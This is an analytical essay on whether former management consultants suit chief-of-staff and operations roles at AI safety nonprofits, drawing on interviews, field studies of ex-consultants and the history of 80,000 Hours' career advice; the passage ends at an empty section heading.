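Garrette and colleagues also recommend starting with questions by default, and with a hypothesis only if the team has good reason to believe it, for example from deep expertise, or has no time for anything else. A consultant new to AI safety doesn't have that expertise, so on this advice they should usually start with questions.

The best example of a changed mind is an HIV project in India, which McLean describes to McKinsey. The starting hypothesis was that travelling men were spreading the virus at truck stops. Ashok Alexander, who led the project, realised early on that working with sex workers would be more effective, since each had 20 to 50 clients. He then spent about a year interviewing more than 1,000 of them and learned that violence was a large part of the problem. The project gave women a way to send a phone message when they were in danger,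 and spread to 673 towns and villages in two years.

McLean says the project stopped the spread of HIV, though a podcast about good problem solving isn't strong evidence of that. The story does show that people trained this way can drop a plausible hypothesis. But Alexander had a year, longer than most consulting projects last, and could talk to people who were already in danger. An AI safety organisation worried about a future catastrophe can't talk to people who have been through it.

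Sometimes, however, an organisation needs a fast answer. 80,000 Hours calls the opportunity cost of leaders' time "enormous", and one chief of staff told it that their work mattered partly because it freed the CEO for more urgent strategic questions. Suppose a government asks for comments on a draft AI law by Friday, and the director has one free hour. Someone who can read the draft and eight responses overnight, then explain which two clauses matter and what to say about them, is very useful even if the analysis is rough.

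Sarrazin jokes about being able to solve any problem over a good dinner with wine, though without much to back up the answer, and thinks that may be fine when the stakes are low. A chief of staff who is new to AI safety may not have enough context to know which questions are low-stakes. For example, signing a joint statement with an AI company might look like a routine publicity decision but could upset half of the organisation's allies.

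Consultants' practice with open-ended questions also depends on their rank, since junior consultants mostly analyse one part of a problem that someone else has broken down. They may have little chance to think about larger questions outside work either. Habiba Islam, who worked at PwC before joining 80,000 Hours, told Agarwalla and colleagues that a busy corporate job leaves little time or "headspace" for thinking about values and which problems matter most. Someone who leaves a firm after two years may therefore be very good at working out how to hire 44 people but have had little practice at deciding whether an organisation should grow that much.

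## What changes when the adviser joins the staff?

A consultant who worked out how a nonprofit could hire 44 people would leave after handing over the plan, but a chief of staff has to do the hiring and will still be there when the plan's mistakes become clear.

Few former consultants have described this change in public, and most of those who have did well afterwards.

### Who is the client now?

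Client management takes at least four skills: finding out what the client needs, setting expectations, winning agreement and giving unwelcome advice. Staff at an AI safety organisation need all four, but they use them with several groups that want different things.

| Skill | Principal | Board | Funders | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what they need | Learn which decisions the principal wants to make personally | Ask members what worries them before the meeting | Find out what they want the grant to achieve | Ask what slows their work down |
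| Setting expectations | Agree what to drop when something urgent comes up | Warn early that costs will exceed the budget | Promise only results that the team can report | Say how long a visa or a purchase will take |
| Winning agreement | Draft the decision and let the principal change it | Talk to members one at a time before a vote | Explain why this project and not another | Let them try a new process before it becomes a rule |
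| Giving unwelcome advice | Say that the plan is wrong | Report that a project is failing | Admit that the money didn't achieve much | Tell a team that it won't get more staff |

A chief of staff's closest equivalent to a client is the principal, the leader they work for. But a consulting project begins with a question that the partner and the client have agreed on, while a chief of staff usually has to find the questions. Oscar Howie has done the job, or something like it, for three leaders of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as it can and has close ties to AI safety. In *“Chief of Staff” models from a long-time Chief of Staff*, Howie says the job exists mainly because many executive roles are too big for one person.

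A chief of staff has to learn what the person they work for would do. GovAI wants someone who can tell which matters need the executive director's attention and which the chief of staff can handle alone. A chief of staff who passes everything on saves the director no time, but one who passes on too little may commit GovAI to a partnership the director would have turned down.

A chief of staff also has more authority than a consultant. Howie thinks the deputy needs a title like "chief of staff", rather than "project manager", to show that they represent the principal and can, to some degree, act alone. At the Center for AI Safety, the chief of staff represents the president in conversations about partnerships and contracts, according to Jobera's copy of the ad. If a chief of staff makes a bad promise in such a conversation, the organisation may have to honour it, whereas a client can ignore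 a consultant's bad idea.

Setting expectations can be harder without a contract. A consulting firm can usually tell a client that extra work will cost more. At GovAI, any project in Washington that nobody else clearly owns falls to the chief of staff, who must do it or find someone who will. Consultants may not be used to refusing work like this. Agarwalla, Grabaak and Glade warn in *Maximizing impact during consulting* that a consultant will rarely want to turn down a project for lack of interest, because firms value a "can do" attitude. A chief of staff who never refuses work will eventually miss something important, such as replying to a funder.

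Consultants should be better prepared for winning agreement, since they are used to meeting the key people before a big presentation. Agarwalla and colleagues describe one consultant who wanted his firm's partners to take an interest in effective altruism. He raised a topic informally with a partner and went further only if the partner reacted well. A COO could do much the same with board members before a budget vote.

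Armstrong (2026) argues in the opinion column *Who needs consultants in the age of AI?* that getting a company to carry out recommended changes is a "contact sport" that only humans can play. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about AI safety organisations, where even the best systems only work if staff use them.

A consultant can rely on the support of the chief executive who hired the firm, and often leaves before the staff get tired of the new system. A head of operations who pushes researchers into a reporting system they hate will have to keep working with them for years, and the researchers may fill in their reports badly.

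Most former consultants have had less practice with funders, because partners and associate partners do most of a firm's selling. The AI Alignment Foundation's ad for a chief of staff lists grant writing, sales and experience with government or foundation grants as bonuses. A former analyst could probably write a good proposal but may never have asked anyone for money.

### From slides to shared documents

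80,000 Hours has argued that long slide decks are unpopular at the small organisations it recommends. It also wants senior operations staff to encourage habits such as writing a proposal before a meeting and documenting how things work.

A slide deck works best with someone in the room to explain it. Bullet points can look like an argument even when one doesn't follow from the last, and the speaker can fill the gap aloud. A memo has to make sense to someone reading it alone, and if it's in a shared document, a colleague can attach a question to the sentence they doubt.

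Shared documents also let more people see unfinished work. At a consulting firm, the manager checks the slides before the client sees them. At a nonprofit, a researcher might open the chief of staff's half-written hiring plan and object to the second paragraph. This could be uncomfortable for someone from Bain, where consultants had a rule of "zero defect". Julia DeWahl, who worked there for three years, says in *A chat with Julia DeWahl, ex Chief of Staff at Opendoor* that the rule meant paying close attention to detail, avoiding careless errors and checking whether an answer made sense or was wrong by a factor of ten.

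The habit of checking is worth keeping, and a former consultant can learn to label a draft as a draft. Minto's pyramid works at least as well in a memo as in a deck. Some audiences still want slides, including the senior Google executives whom DeepMind's strategy staff brief. The complaint about decks comes from career advisers, not from former consultants who struggled without them, and relying on decks is probably the easiest habit to change.

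### Living with the decision

A COO stays to carry out the plan, as 80,000 Hours' expert pointed out. The essay *From Operating Executive to Advisor* (2020) describes a move the other way, by a former chief technology officer who had been responsible for a budget, hired and fired people and lived with the consequences, and then spent a year as an adviser with McKinsey and a few other companies. The work differed in ways the writer hadn't fully expected, and a consultant who joins an organisation's staff will probably find some surprises too.

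DeWahl left Bain to become the tenth employee of Opendoor, a company that buys and sells homes, and later served as its chief of staff. At Bain she had never been directly responsible for operations, so she had never made mistakes like setting up an automated email incorrectly or failing to train a new employee properly. She had to learn about these at Opendoor.

She also says she developed her judgement by doing the work herself. On sales calls she learned which phrases worked and what tone of voice meant a customer was unsure. This later helped her decide on the sales script and how many staff the company needed for every 100 customers.

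The plan to double the nonprofit is based on 80% of people accepting their offers. If only 60% do, the 55 offers bring in 33 people, which is 11 too few. Making up the difference takes 19 more offers, which means 76 more finalists and 456 more hours of staff time. A consultant could have mentioned this risk in the memo, but the chief of staff has to notice the low acceptance rate in the second month, find out why people are saying no, and perhaps phone a candidate who is about to accept a job at Anthropic.

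Sar suggests that a consultant has to unlearn a lot to do this work, but DeWahl disagrees. She thinks careful analysis at Bain and detailed work at Opendoor gave her a good base, and that people add strategic thinking on top of it. But Opendoor could see fairly quickly whether customers were selling their homes to it, so she had better feedback there than most people in AI safety get.

Some accounts from closer to the field are also encouraging. Former consultants who had moved to effective altruism organisations told Agarwalla, Lichy and Grabaak, for their guide, that the change was positive. They found the work challenging and fun, and had more autonomy than before. But the guide came from a network that helps consultants make such moves, now called Consultants for Impact (2024). It drew on people already pursuing careers of this kind, so it probably missed those who had tried the move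 and returned to consulting.

Zachary Robinson is perhaps the most successful example. In *Zachary Robinson*, a profile on a site that promotes effective altruism, Robinson describes starting at Bain, working at a start-up and then taking a research job at the funder Open Philanthropy. Robinson became its chief of staff and now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. The profile credits skills from both consulting and the start-up, so it's hard to tell how much Bain contributed. Unlike someone hired directly from a consulting firm, Robinson also had time to learn how Open Philanthropy worked before becoming its chief of staff.

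Former consultants may be well suited to working behind the scenes. GovAI wants a chief of staff who is content to do this without always getting public credit, and 80,000 Hours warns that operations work brings less recognition than research. Consultants should be fairly used to this, since the client's executives normally announce the decision.

### Building the first version

Another problem, according to 80,000 Hours, is that consultants learn to improve the systems of large organisations, while a small nonprofit needs someone to set up and run its systems. A consultant who helps a bank pay its suppliers faster can start by analysing thousands of invoices, but a nonprofit with six employees may have a founder who pays the bills, no written process and very little data.

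Someone there has to choose a payroll provider and check that the first payslips are right, even if a contractor does the rest. Someone also has to run the first hiring round, which at GovAI includes finding candidates, looking after them during the process and helping the new person settle in. GovAI's chief of staff also works with its operations team to find and set up an office, and tests which events are worth holding. A consultant who has only worked with large companies could easily make this work too complicated, for example by designing a five-stage approval process for an organisation that spends $2,000 a month.

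Former consultants can also struggle with unfamiliar software. When DeWahl left Bain in 2014, she didn't know the databases, customer-tracking software and internal tools that Opendoor used, and she was surprised that Bain hadn't taught her any of them. She has since heard that consulting firms are using more of these tools, so people who leave now may have less trouble.

Some consulting jobs, though, are much closer to the work of a small nonprofit. Habiba Islam specialised in operations for public bodies and nonprofits, according to Hear This Idea's *Habiba Islam on Planning a High-Impact Career and Ambitious Altruism*. She then left PwC to become a senior administrator at two Oxford research institutes, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast. These were the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, including AI, and the Global Priorities Institute, which studied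 how to do the most good. Islam told Agarwalla and colleagues that consulting had prepared her well for the job, and that the new work was much more fun.

Islam's move into running a small research organisation is the most direct evidence against the claim about the wrong setting. But she had worked on operations for clients that weren't companies, at a firm that does more implementation than McKinsey. Someone who had spent three years valuing supermarkets might have found the same job much harder.

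Experience with large organisations also becomes more relevant as a nonprofit grows. A nonprofit with 80 staff needs salary bands, department budgets and a clear rule about who can approve what, and someone who has seen several large organisations handle these may have useful ideas. But 80,000 Hours' example of a top candidate is someone who led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more, and most consultants have not done either.

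Former consultants may have more relevant experience than they realise. In feedback on applications for an operations job, Sidhu-Brar describes candidates from consulting, communications and people management who wrote mainly about how their experience would transfer. Some might have done better to write less about their most impressive work and more about whatever was closest to the job. For people just out of university, even organising a group trip or helping a friend with a visa was a useful sign of ability. So a consultant who keeps a local charity's accounts at weekends should probably mention that before any large client projects.

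### Managing people for longer than a project

People who leave consulting after two or three years have usually never been anyone's manager. 80,000 Hours describes good delegation as setting clear goals, staying involved, giving feedback and holding people accountable. An engagement manager does all of this, but only until the project ends. If one of the consultants is weak, the manager can do some of the work personally and ask for somebody else next time. The head of operations at a nonprofit with 15 staff has no one to swap in, so they have to help a weak employee improve, change the employee's job or eventually dismiss them.

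Former consultants may also have to handle matters that other departments handle at a consulting firm, such as pay, parental leave and a good employee who feels stuck. DeWahl gives the example of a new employee who doesn't get enough training, which is less likely to happen at Bain because the firm has a training programme.

On the other hand, consultants get early practice at working with people they don't manage. Agarwalla and colleagues say that project teams often include the client's employees. A 23-year-old analyst may need sales figures from a client's accountant who is busy and reports to someone else. The analyst can't order the accountant to send them, and a chief of staff who needs a progress report from a senior researcher is in a similar position.

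Former consultants' inexperience in managing the same people year after year matters more in some jobs than in others. A chief of staff who supports one executive may have no reports at first, while a COO might start with ten. Agarwalla, Lichy and Grabaak think that consultants who stay until they are managers can move into top management jobs at small organisations. That seems plausible for people who have led several teams, though they would still be new to long-term management. Robinson built and led teams as chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, after time at a start-up and a research job.

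### Telling the principal that the plan is wrong

A consulting firm wants the client to hire it again, so its consultants have a reason to soften bad news. Someone who has worked this way for years might do the same with a principal. This worry is reasonable but unconfirmed. Neither Robinson nor Islam mentions having been too deferential, though people rarely admit to it.

McKinsey says its consultants have an obligation to dissent. A consultant who annoys a client by disagreeing can move to another project, but a chief of staff who annoys the principal may lose the job. Former consultants could therefore feel more pressure to agree after joining the staff, although those who care about the mission also have a stronger reason to speak up.

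GovAI's ad shows how the two demands can conflict. The chief of staff should be happy to put the principal's priorities first, and has to represent them faithfully when the leaders can't be there. But GovAI also wants recommendations on how to improve its approach. The simplest way to do both is to argue with the director in private before a decision, then carry out the decision properly even if the director wasn't convinced.

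The job gets harder when the chief of staff has strong views about what would do the most good. Agarwalla and colleagues describe a consultant on a cost-cutting project who designed the first proposal to keep the client's sustainability budget mostly intact and take the savings from back-office areas such as HR and finance. The client may have been happy with this. But a chief of staff who thinks AI policy matters more than research, and quietly writes a budget to match, has taken a decision that belonged to the principal. It would be better to put the choice in the memo, with the cost of each option.

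Disagreeing may be easier at some organisations in the field than at a consulting firm. Robinson found that people at Open Philanthropy questioned whether they were doing the right thing more seriously than people at any earlier workplace had. The profile is meant to attract people to effective altruism, so it was unlikely to include complaints. But if it's accurate, a chief of staff there who doubted a plan would have had a good chance of being heard.

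A chief of staff who thinks the nonprofit shouldn't double in size should say so before it makes 55 offers, because some of the people who accept will leave other jobs to join.

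## What does research on former consultants in other sectors show?

Robinson, DeWahl and Islam all did well after leaving consulting, but three cases can't show what usually happens. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of former consultants at AI safety organisations. The nearest research is about Swedish companies, Indian cotton mills, start-ups and former General Electric executives. Different studies cover the people themselves, their methods, and whether they suit a new employer.

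### Firms that hire former consultants

The most direct evidence comes from *Rare Wisdom or Hot Air* (Distel, Schubert and Sofka, 2026), which followed 99,927 Swedish firms. Between 2010 and 2015, 2,910 of them hired a former consultant as a manager. The study covers all business consultancies, not just the famous strategy firms, and counts only people who had left consulting within the previous three years.

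Firms became more productive after these hires. Suppose a firm produces $100,000 of value per employee, after subtracting the cost of its supplies. At the study's average growth rate of 4%, that figure would reach $104,000 the next year. It would reach about $104,700 with one extra manager who had not worked in consulting, and about $109,700 with one extra former consultant.

This is a surprisingly large effect for one person, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percentage points.

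Distel and colleagues emphasise that former consultants reorganise firms. Each former consultant hired was associated with about 0.6 more site openings or closures the following year, compared with an average of 0.07 per firm. But they estimate that this reorganisation accounts for only 0.35 percentage points of extra growth, or about 6% of the total. The study therefore doesn't show how former consultants produced most of the improvement.

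Growth was clearly faster only in the first year. The estimates for the next two years were also positive but too uncertain to rely on, so firms did not necessarily lose what they had gained. Former consultants rose to top management nearly twice as often as other outside hires (1.3% a year against 0.7%), but they were slightly more likely to have left after two years. For a small nonprofit, losing a COO that soon could undo much of the benefit.

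The study isn't an experiment, so the firms may have improved for other reasons. They hired former consultants relatively more often when their growth had slowed. A board that has already decided to restructure might hire a former consultant to do it, and the firm might have recovered anyway. Distel and colleagues use statistical methods to correct for this and find similar results among firms that had been growing quickly, but they can't rule out this explanation.

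The results mostly reflect larger businesses, which were much more likely to hire former consultants, although the average firm in the data had about 25 employees, close to the size of many AI safety organisations. The data also leave out the public sector. Productivity is hard to measure at a nonprofit that gives its research away, because it has no sales from which to calculate it. Closing sites raised productivity more clearly than opening them did, but an organisation with one office has little scope to close sites.

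### Training or selection?

The Economist's *Do consultants make good CEOs?* (2025) offers a rougher comparison for the elite firms, covering large American companies run by people who had worked at McKinsey, BCG or Bain. Since January 2010 these companies had returned 677% to shareholders, against 584% for a benchmark with the same mix of industries, a difference of a little under one percentage point a year. The index used for the comparison gives more weight to more valuable companies, so a giant such as Alphabet, Google's parent, can have a large effect on the result. The Economist acknowledges that the analysis isn't comprehensive.

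Even if former consultants make better managers, consulting may not be the reason. McKinsey gets roughly a million applications a year for 10,000 jobs, according to Fortune (2023). Someone who can get one of those jobs might have done well anywhere. Later employers then select again from those who want to leave consulting.

A good way to separate training from selection would be to compare people who accepted an offer from McKinsey with people who turned one down, since both groups would have passed the same interviews. If those who joined were better managers ten years later, McKinsey's training would be a more plausible explanation, although people who turn down McKinsey may be unusual in other ways.

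The Swedish study can't make this comparison because it adjusts for differences between firms, such as their size and how many of their staff have degrees, but not for how able each new manager was before going into consulting.

Experience after consulting matters too. Fortune counts 47 Fortune 500 chief executives who had worked at a large consulting firm. None went straight from consulting to the top job, so they had time to learn how to run something first, as Robinson did.

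In Sweden, 68% of the consultants who left to become managers elsewhere were already managers at their consultancy, while most of those who stayed were in more junior roles. The results therefore provide little evidence about someone who leaves Bain after two years as an analyst.

An AI safety organisation that wants to improve its existing staff needs to know whether the useful part of former consultants' ability can be taught. When it is choosing between two candidates, it may not care where their ability came from.

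### Teaching the method to other people

Randomised trials can help with this because chance decides who gets the training, so the two groups should be about equally able. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four trials covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. The researchers taught some founders to set out a theory of the problem they wanted to solve, derive hypotheses from it and test them. A good consulting team treats its provisional answer in a fairly similar way.

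The trained founders were more likely to abandon their idea. They were also more likely to make one or two radical changes to it, such as choosing a different kind of customer, rather than none or more than two. On average, their firms performed better.

This finding is some evidence against the worry that starting with a hypothesis makes people cling to it. Camuffo and colleagues think the training made founders more aware of what could go wrong, so they wanted better evidence before continuing. The finding also suggests that an AI safety organisation could teach part of the consulting method to people who have never worked at a consulting firm.

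The first trial had only 116 founders, too few to reliably detect the effect on abandoning ideas, but all three later trials found it. FORRT's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the 2024 study as a successful replication and lists no others. But Camuffo led both studies, and the 2024 study includes the original data, so this isn't an independent check.

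Founders also get clearer feedback than AI safety organisations do. If nobody will pay for a product, its founder has a strong reason to stop. Someone at a nonprofit who has learned to test hypotheses might test whether people like a fellowship, because that is easy to measure, and never find out whether it works.

### Advice compared with help

The Indian trial instead tested whether the management practices consultants introduce improve a business and last after the consultants leave. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 28 plants belonging to 17 textile firms near Mumbai. All the plants got a month of diagnosis from an international consulting firm, with recommendations at the end. Some, chosen at random, also got four months of help carrying out the recommendations.

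The consultants recommended 38 practices, such as monitoring quality defects daily and keeping track of stocks of yarn. The plants used these shares of them:

| Plants | Before the trial | At the end, in 2011 | In 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Advice alone produced about a third of the increase that advice and help produced together. Output rose 9.4% in the firms that got help compared with the others, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that profits increased by about $325,000 a year per plant. This fits the view that a COO who stays to carry out a plan can achieve more than a consultant who only recommends one.

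The consultants' help took time to work, partly because many of the firms' directors were sceptical. The consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and moved on to harder ones once the first changes produced results. A new head of operations could do the same with researchers who dislike processes, perhaps by fixing expense claims before changing how they plan their work.

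By 2017 the plants had dropped many of the practices, but those that had received help were still well ahead of the others. Two of the researchers had worked at a leading consulting firm, where people generally believed that such improvements lasted about three years, so these lasted longer than expected. Plants were more likely to drop a practice when their manager changed or when the directors were busy, both of which are common at a nonprofit that is doubling in size.

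Worker productivity was 35% higher in the firms that had received help, partly because they employed fewer people. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports that these firms had cut their staff by a quarter. An AI safety organisation short of good people is unlikely to want to cut staff.

The trial's results probably apply more to payroll, purchasing and hiring than to strategy. The 38 practices were already standard in factories in richer countries, so the consultants knew roughly what good management looked like. Nobody has an equally well-tested list for deciding which AI safety research to fund. The firms were also large, with about 270 employees on average. Bloom and colleagues cite two studies in which smaller firms received less intensive consulting and gradually dropped the new practices over three years.

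*What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) provides newer evidence from a rich country. It uses Belgian tax records to identify companies that suddenly spent much more on one or more of the ten largest strategy and management consultancies. Over the next five years, value added per worker was 3.6% higher on average than in similar companies. Smaller and less productive clients gained more, but a "smaller" client in this study may be much larger than most AI safety organisations. The typical increase in spending was about €600,000, or 3% of the wage bill, which implies a wage bill of around €20 million.

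The companies chose to hire consultants, so some of the gain may have other causes. Bijnens and colleagues also discuss whether consultants mainly give outside approval to decisions managers have already made. If so, consultants lose some of their value when they join the staff. A director who wants to close a programme can show an unhappy board McKinsey's report, but a memo from the director's own chief of staff won't carry the same authority.

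### The new employer and its staff

A person can do very well at one organisation and badly at the next. *Are Leaders Portable?* (2006), by Groysberg, McLean and Nohria, studied 20 former General Electric executives who went on to run other companies. According to *Proof That the Right Leader Matters* (2012), a blog post by an executive search consultant, the best company gained more than 60% a year for its shareholders and the worst lost 30%, after adjusting for industry, size and volatility. The researchers explained this range by arguing that managers' skills transfer only when they suit the new company's situation.

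Investors seem to have been more confident about chief executives trained at General Electric. Lehmberg, Rowe, White and Phillips studied chief executives appointed between 1977 and 2002, according to Western News, a university news site. Share prices rose within a day when a company appointed someone trained at General Electric, but not when it appointed someone else. The rise reflects what investors expected of these people, not how they performed, and hiring managers could likewise expect too much of someone with McKinsey on their CV.

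Twenty executives is a small sample, and chief executives' results might vary a lot. These executives had also come from inside a company, so they had probably managed more people for longer than most consultants have. But fit seems likely to matter at least as much for consultants, who may be changing the kind of job they do as well as their employer.

*Managers as consultants*, by Sturdy, Wright and Wylie, is the best source on how colleagues react. It draws on 136 interviews, held in Britain and Australia between 2007 and 2011, with managers who worked like consultants inside large organisations and with some of their internal clients. Most of these managers gave advice and ran projects without formal responsibility for the changes they recommended, much like a chief of staff.

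Many employers hired former consultants because they expected them to be keen on change and good at diagnosing problems. But the former consultants often got more done once they seemed less like outsiders. One manager described having to break a former consultant, early on, of the habit of presenting slides with three options. This suggests that people can lose the habit of relying on decks, though some former consultants felt that adapting this way undermined their expertise.

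Colleagues also argued about who deserved the credit. One client at a communications company appreciated the project managers from an internal consulting team, but insisted that her own department was delivering the change. The team also forced people to adopt a new approach because they would never have chosen it themselves, and this lost it much of their trust. A chief of staff at a research organisation could easily face the same disputes over credit and loss of trust.

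Distel and colleagues quote a harsher view from Joe Kaeser, the former head of Siemens, who thinks consultants learn management tools systematically but are often below average in empathy and social conformity. Too little empathy would be a problem in a chief of staff, but too little conformity might be less of a problem in a field where people welcome questions about whether their plans make sense.

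These interviews also come closer to nonprofits and government than the other research does, since 25 were in public administration and 22 in healthcare and education. But many of the managers, especially in the public sector, had never worked for a consulting firm. Sturdy and colleagues say in their book *Management as Consultancy* that managers in this kind of job are only sometimes former external consultants. The interviews are good evidence of the job's tensions, but they don't measure how well anyone did it.

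Some of those tensions had little to do with the person's ability. In a British government department, the manager of one team asked the board if the team could help deliver its plan. The board discussed this for twenty minutes and told the team to carry on as before. The department later disbanded the team for not being strategic enough. A bank closed a similar team for being too entrepreneurial. A former consultant who is offered a chief-of-staff job should therefore ask whether the principal wants advice on strategy or only help carrying it out.

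## How has 80,000 Hours changed its advice on consulting?

For more than ten years, 80,000 Hours has advised people on whether to become consultants, and its advice has changed a good deal. The advice rests mostly on a few interviews and on impressions of people it has coached, so it is better evidence of what its advisers believed than of how consulting affects a career.

### The promising path of 2015

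In May 2015, 80,000 Hours' *New in-depth profile on management consulting* called consulting "a promising path" with high earnings and good career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that improve a person's later options. It recommended consulting to people with strong academic records who were unsure of their long-term plans or had no high-impact alternative available. It also suggested consulting to some people who wanted to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate a lot of the salary.

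80,000 Hours put the chance of becoming a partner at about 10%. Nick Beckstead, who did the research, gives two grounds for this in the full report. One consultant thought that, among associates who want to become partners, about half make each promotion. There are three promotions between associate and partner, which gives one in eight. Duff McDonald's history of McKinsey says that one in five associates in the 1990s became principals and half of those became directors, which gives one in ten.

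Both calculations start at associate, which at McKinsey is one rank above analyst, the job new graduates take. A consultant also told 80,000 Hours that 10–20% of analysts became associates directly, while 25–50% went to business school at the firm's expense and had to come back for at least 18 months. If everyone who went to business school came back and one associate in ten became a partner, a new graduate's chance of becoming a partner would be only about 4–7%.

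80,000 Hours said it had a limited understanding of how much good consultants do directly. It guessed that a software engineer at Google created more value in a year than someone at McKinsey, but called this speculative. Its main sources were an interview with one analyst, a guidebook for applicants and McDonald's book.

The report mentioned some of the jobs that former consultants now take at AI safety organisations. Common next steps after two or three years in consulting included joining a company's strategy team or becoming chief of staff to a senior official or chief executive. The chief-of-staff work was often fairly administrative, but it came with a helpful mentor.

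### A slow correction

By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours thought it had made mistakes in its advice on consulting. It had put consulting at the top of a career ranking and had stressed flexibility too much in its career guide. As a result, some of its keenest readers were aiming for consulting, which it thought was rarely the best start for people focused on its top problems. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) explains this in a section on how people misunderstood the group's views on career capital, and 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reproduces the explanation.

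The explanation depends on a distinction between flexible career capital, which is useful in many careers, and narrow career capital, which is useful in a few. Knowing how to run a meeting is flexible because it helps in almost any job, whereas knowing how AI companies test their models helps a lot, but in far fewer jobs.

80,000 Hours planned to publish an article about this in January 2018. Benjamin Todd, its co-founder, drafted two but was short of time and published neither. The old guide stayed up for about another year before the group added a note, so a student choosing a first job in 2018 could easily have followed advice that 80,000 Hours no longer believed.

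80,000 Hours finally published the article in 2019 as *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups*, by Todd. He still thought consulting was good for career capital, especially for practical people, but that someone with an offer from a top firm had perhaps a 65% chance or more of finding something better if they searched more widely. His suggestions included a research assistant's job at a think tank, a degree in economics or machine learning, a non-technical job at an AI company, and a promising start-up. The 2015 profile is still online, but 80,000 Hours has added a warning that it overstates the case for consulting for many people.

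Todd doesn't explain where the 65% comes from. Elsewhere in the article, he guesses that consulting is the best option for perhaps 10% of the kind of people who could get in. Together, the two guesses imply that up to a quarter of these people have a better option but wouldn't find it even with a wide search.

The search is also hard to time, because consulting firms make offers around September, while other employers and graduate schools mostly decide between December and February. A student may therefore have to turn down Bain before knowing whether they will get something better. Todd advises trying out the alternatives before the final year of university, for example through a policy internship.

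Most of the reasons Todd gives for the change concern 80,000 Hours' broader views on careers rather than consulting itself. The organisation had come to favour policy and research jobs in specialised areas, and it thought less of earning to give. It had also become more confident about which problems were most important, so it saw less value in keeping options open. A graduate who is less sure which problems matter most could reasonably still want that flexibility.

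The blog post *The career and the community* (2019) argued against the move towards specific skills, on the grounds that people often become influential because of their career capital more broadly, not primarily because of their skills.

### Consulting or a good nonprofit?

Todd compares strategy consulting with a job at a good nonprofit that works on one of 80,000 Hours' top problems. Todd intends this as a hard test, because people often think nonprofits are especially bad for career capital. Todd concludes that consulting is clearly better only for savings.

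| | Strategy firm | Good nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Able colleagues and a large alumni network, mostly in business | Experts, mentors and possible future collaborators |
| Knowledge | Whatever clients do, such as sewage or Japanese banks' IT systems | The problem itself, such as AI policy |
| Skills | Communication, problem solving and professionalism, with formal training | Earlier practice at managing, if only volunteers or freelancers |
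| Savings | High pay, though people often save less than they hoped | Usually lower pay |
| Credentials | A famous name that signals general ability | Evidence of relevant skills and motivation |

The argument about knowledge is the most convincing. A graduate who spends two years at an AI policy institute hears the field's arguments every day, while an analyst at Bain who works 60 hours a week has to read about them after work.

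Whether a nonprofit offers better contacts depends on the job the person wants later. A researcher benefits from knowing other researchers, but a head of operations who needs to find a finance director might get more help from former colleagues at BCG. Todd does accept that outside contacts can bring new people into the field.

On skills, Todd thinks consultants learn about operations in organisations that are too large. Todd also argues that people mostly learn to manage by doing it, and that consultants rarely manage anyone for some years. But supervising three volunteers at a conference isn't much like managing a colleague whose work has been disappointing for six months, and a young nonprofit may have nobody who can tell a new manager what they are doing wrong. Todd concedes that consultancies spend much more on training. One BCG consultant told Agarwalla and colleagues that they had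 four weeks of training before their first project.

On credentials, Todd says that anyone who can get a job at McKinsey can probably already show that they are clever and hard-working, for example with their grades. This is true of someone with top marks from Oxford, but if the hiring manager has never heard of the candidate's university, McKinsey may be the first familiar name on the CV. Todd also suggests that a year at GovAI might impress employers in AI policy more than a year in business, which seems right.

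The comparison also assumes that the graduate can get the nonprofit job. In 2015, 80,000 Hours put acceptance rates at the top consulting firms at around 1–3%. GovAI now accepts about 0.5% of applicants to its fellowship. The two attract different applicants, so the lower rate doesn't prove that GovAI is harder to get into, but someone with an offer from McKinsey can't count on a place at GovAI. Their alternative to consulting may be a typical nonprofit job, and Todd still believes that prestigious corporate jobs are often better than those for career capital.

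### The people it had advised

Todd thinks real careers support this analysis. Over seven years, 80,000 Hours had seen a number of people take prestigious corporate jobs and then return to work it considered directly useful. According to Todd, most of them hadn't obviously gained better skills or got ahead of people who had done such work all along. Some of the second group had raised millions of dollars for charity or founded new fields.

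This is weak evidence. Todd doesn't say how many people were in each group, and only some of the second group had impressive achievements. Someone with a chance of founding a new field at 23 is also less likely to join Deloitte, so the groups may have been different from the start. On the other hand, Todd looks only at people who came back. Including those who meant to leave business and never did would make corporate jobs look worse.

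80,000 Hours had also overestimated its own effect on people's careers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at a funder, followed up some of its biggest success stories from 2018 and asked what would have happened without it. Some people gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed, and Cotra estimated that it had overstated its impact by a factor of two. In its 2019 review, 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it had found that year. Judging the effect of career advice, like judging the effect of a consulting job, requires guessing what a person would otherwise have done.

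In 2015, all the junior consultants 80,000 Hours had spoken to said they had learned a lot, but about a quarter of the people it had coached into consulting found the work stressful and unenjoyable. Todd's later verdict could still be right, because those who learned a lot at Bain might have learned as much elsewhere.

Todd quotes only one former consultant at length, Lewis Bollard, who worked at Bain for a year and later ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animal welfare. Bollard says he took the job partly because he wasn't ready to work full-time for animals, and partly because jobs were scarce. He doesn't think he gained many useful skills. In episode 8 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (2017), he says consulting wasn't essential in his case.

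But Bollard left long before he would have run a team, and his later job was to research and choose grants, not to manage an organisation. The part of his account most relevant to a future COO is favourable. In the answer that Todd quotes, he also says that people who want to work in nonprofit management can learn "some really useful skills" from consulting.

Todd's other example is himself. He would probably have gone into investing without 80,000 Hours, and he believes that working there gave him better career capital. That may well be true, but few graduates with an offer from BCG have the alternative of running an organisation they helped to found.

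### The consultants' reply

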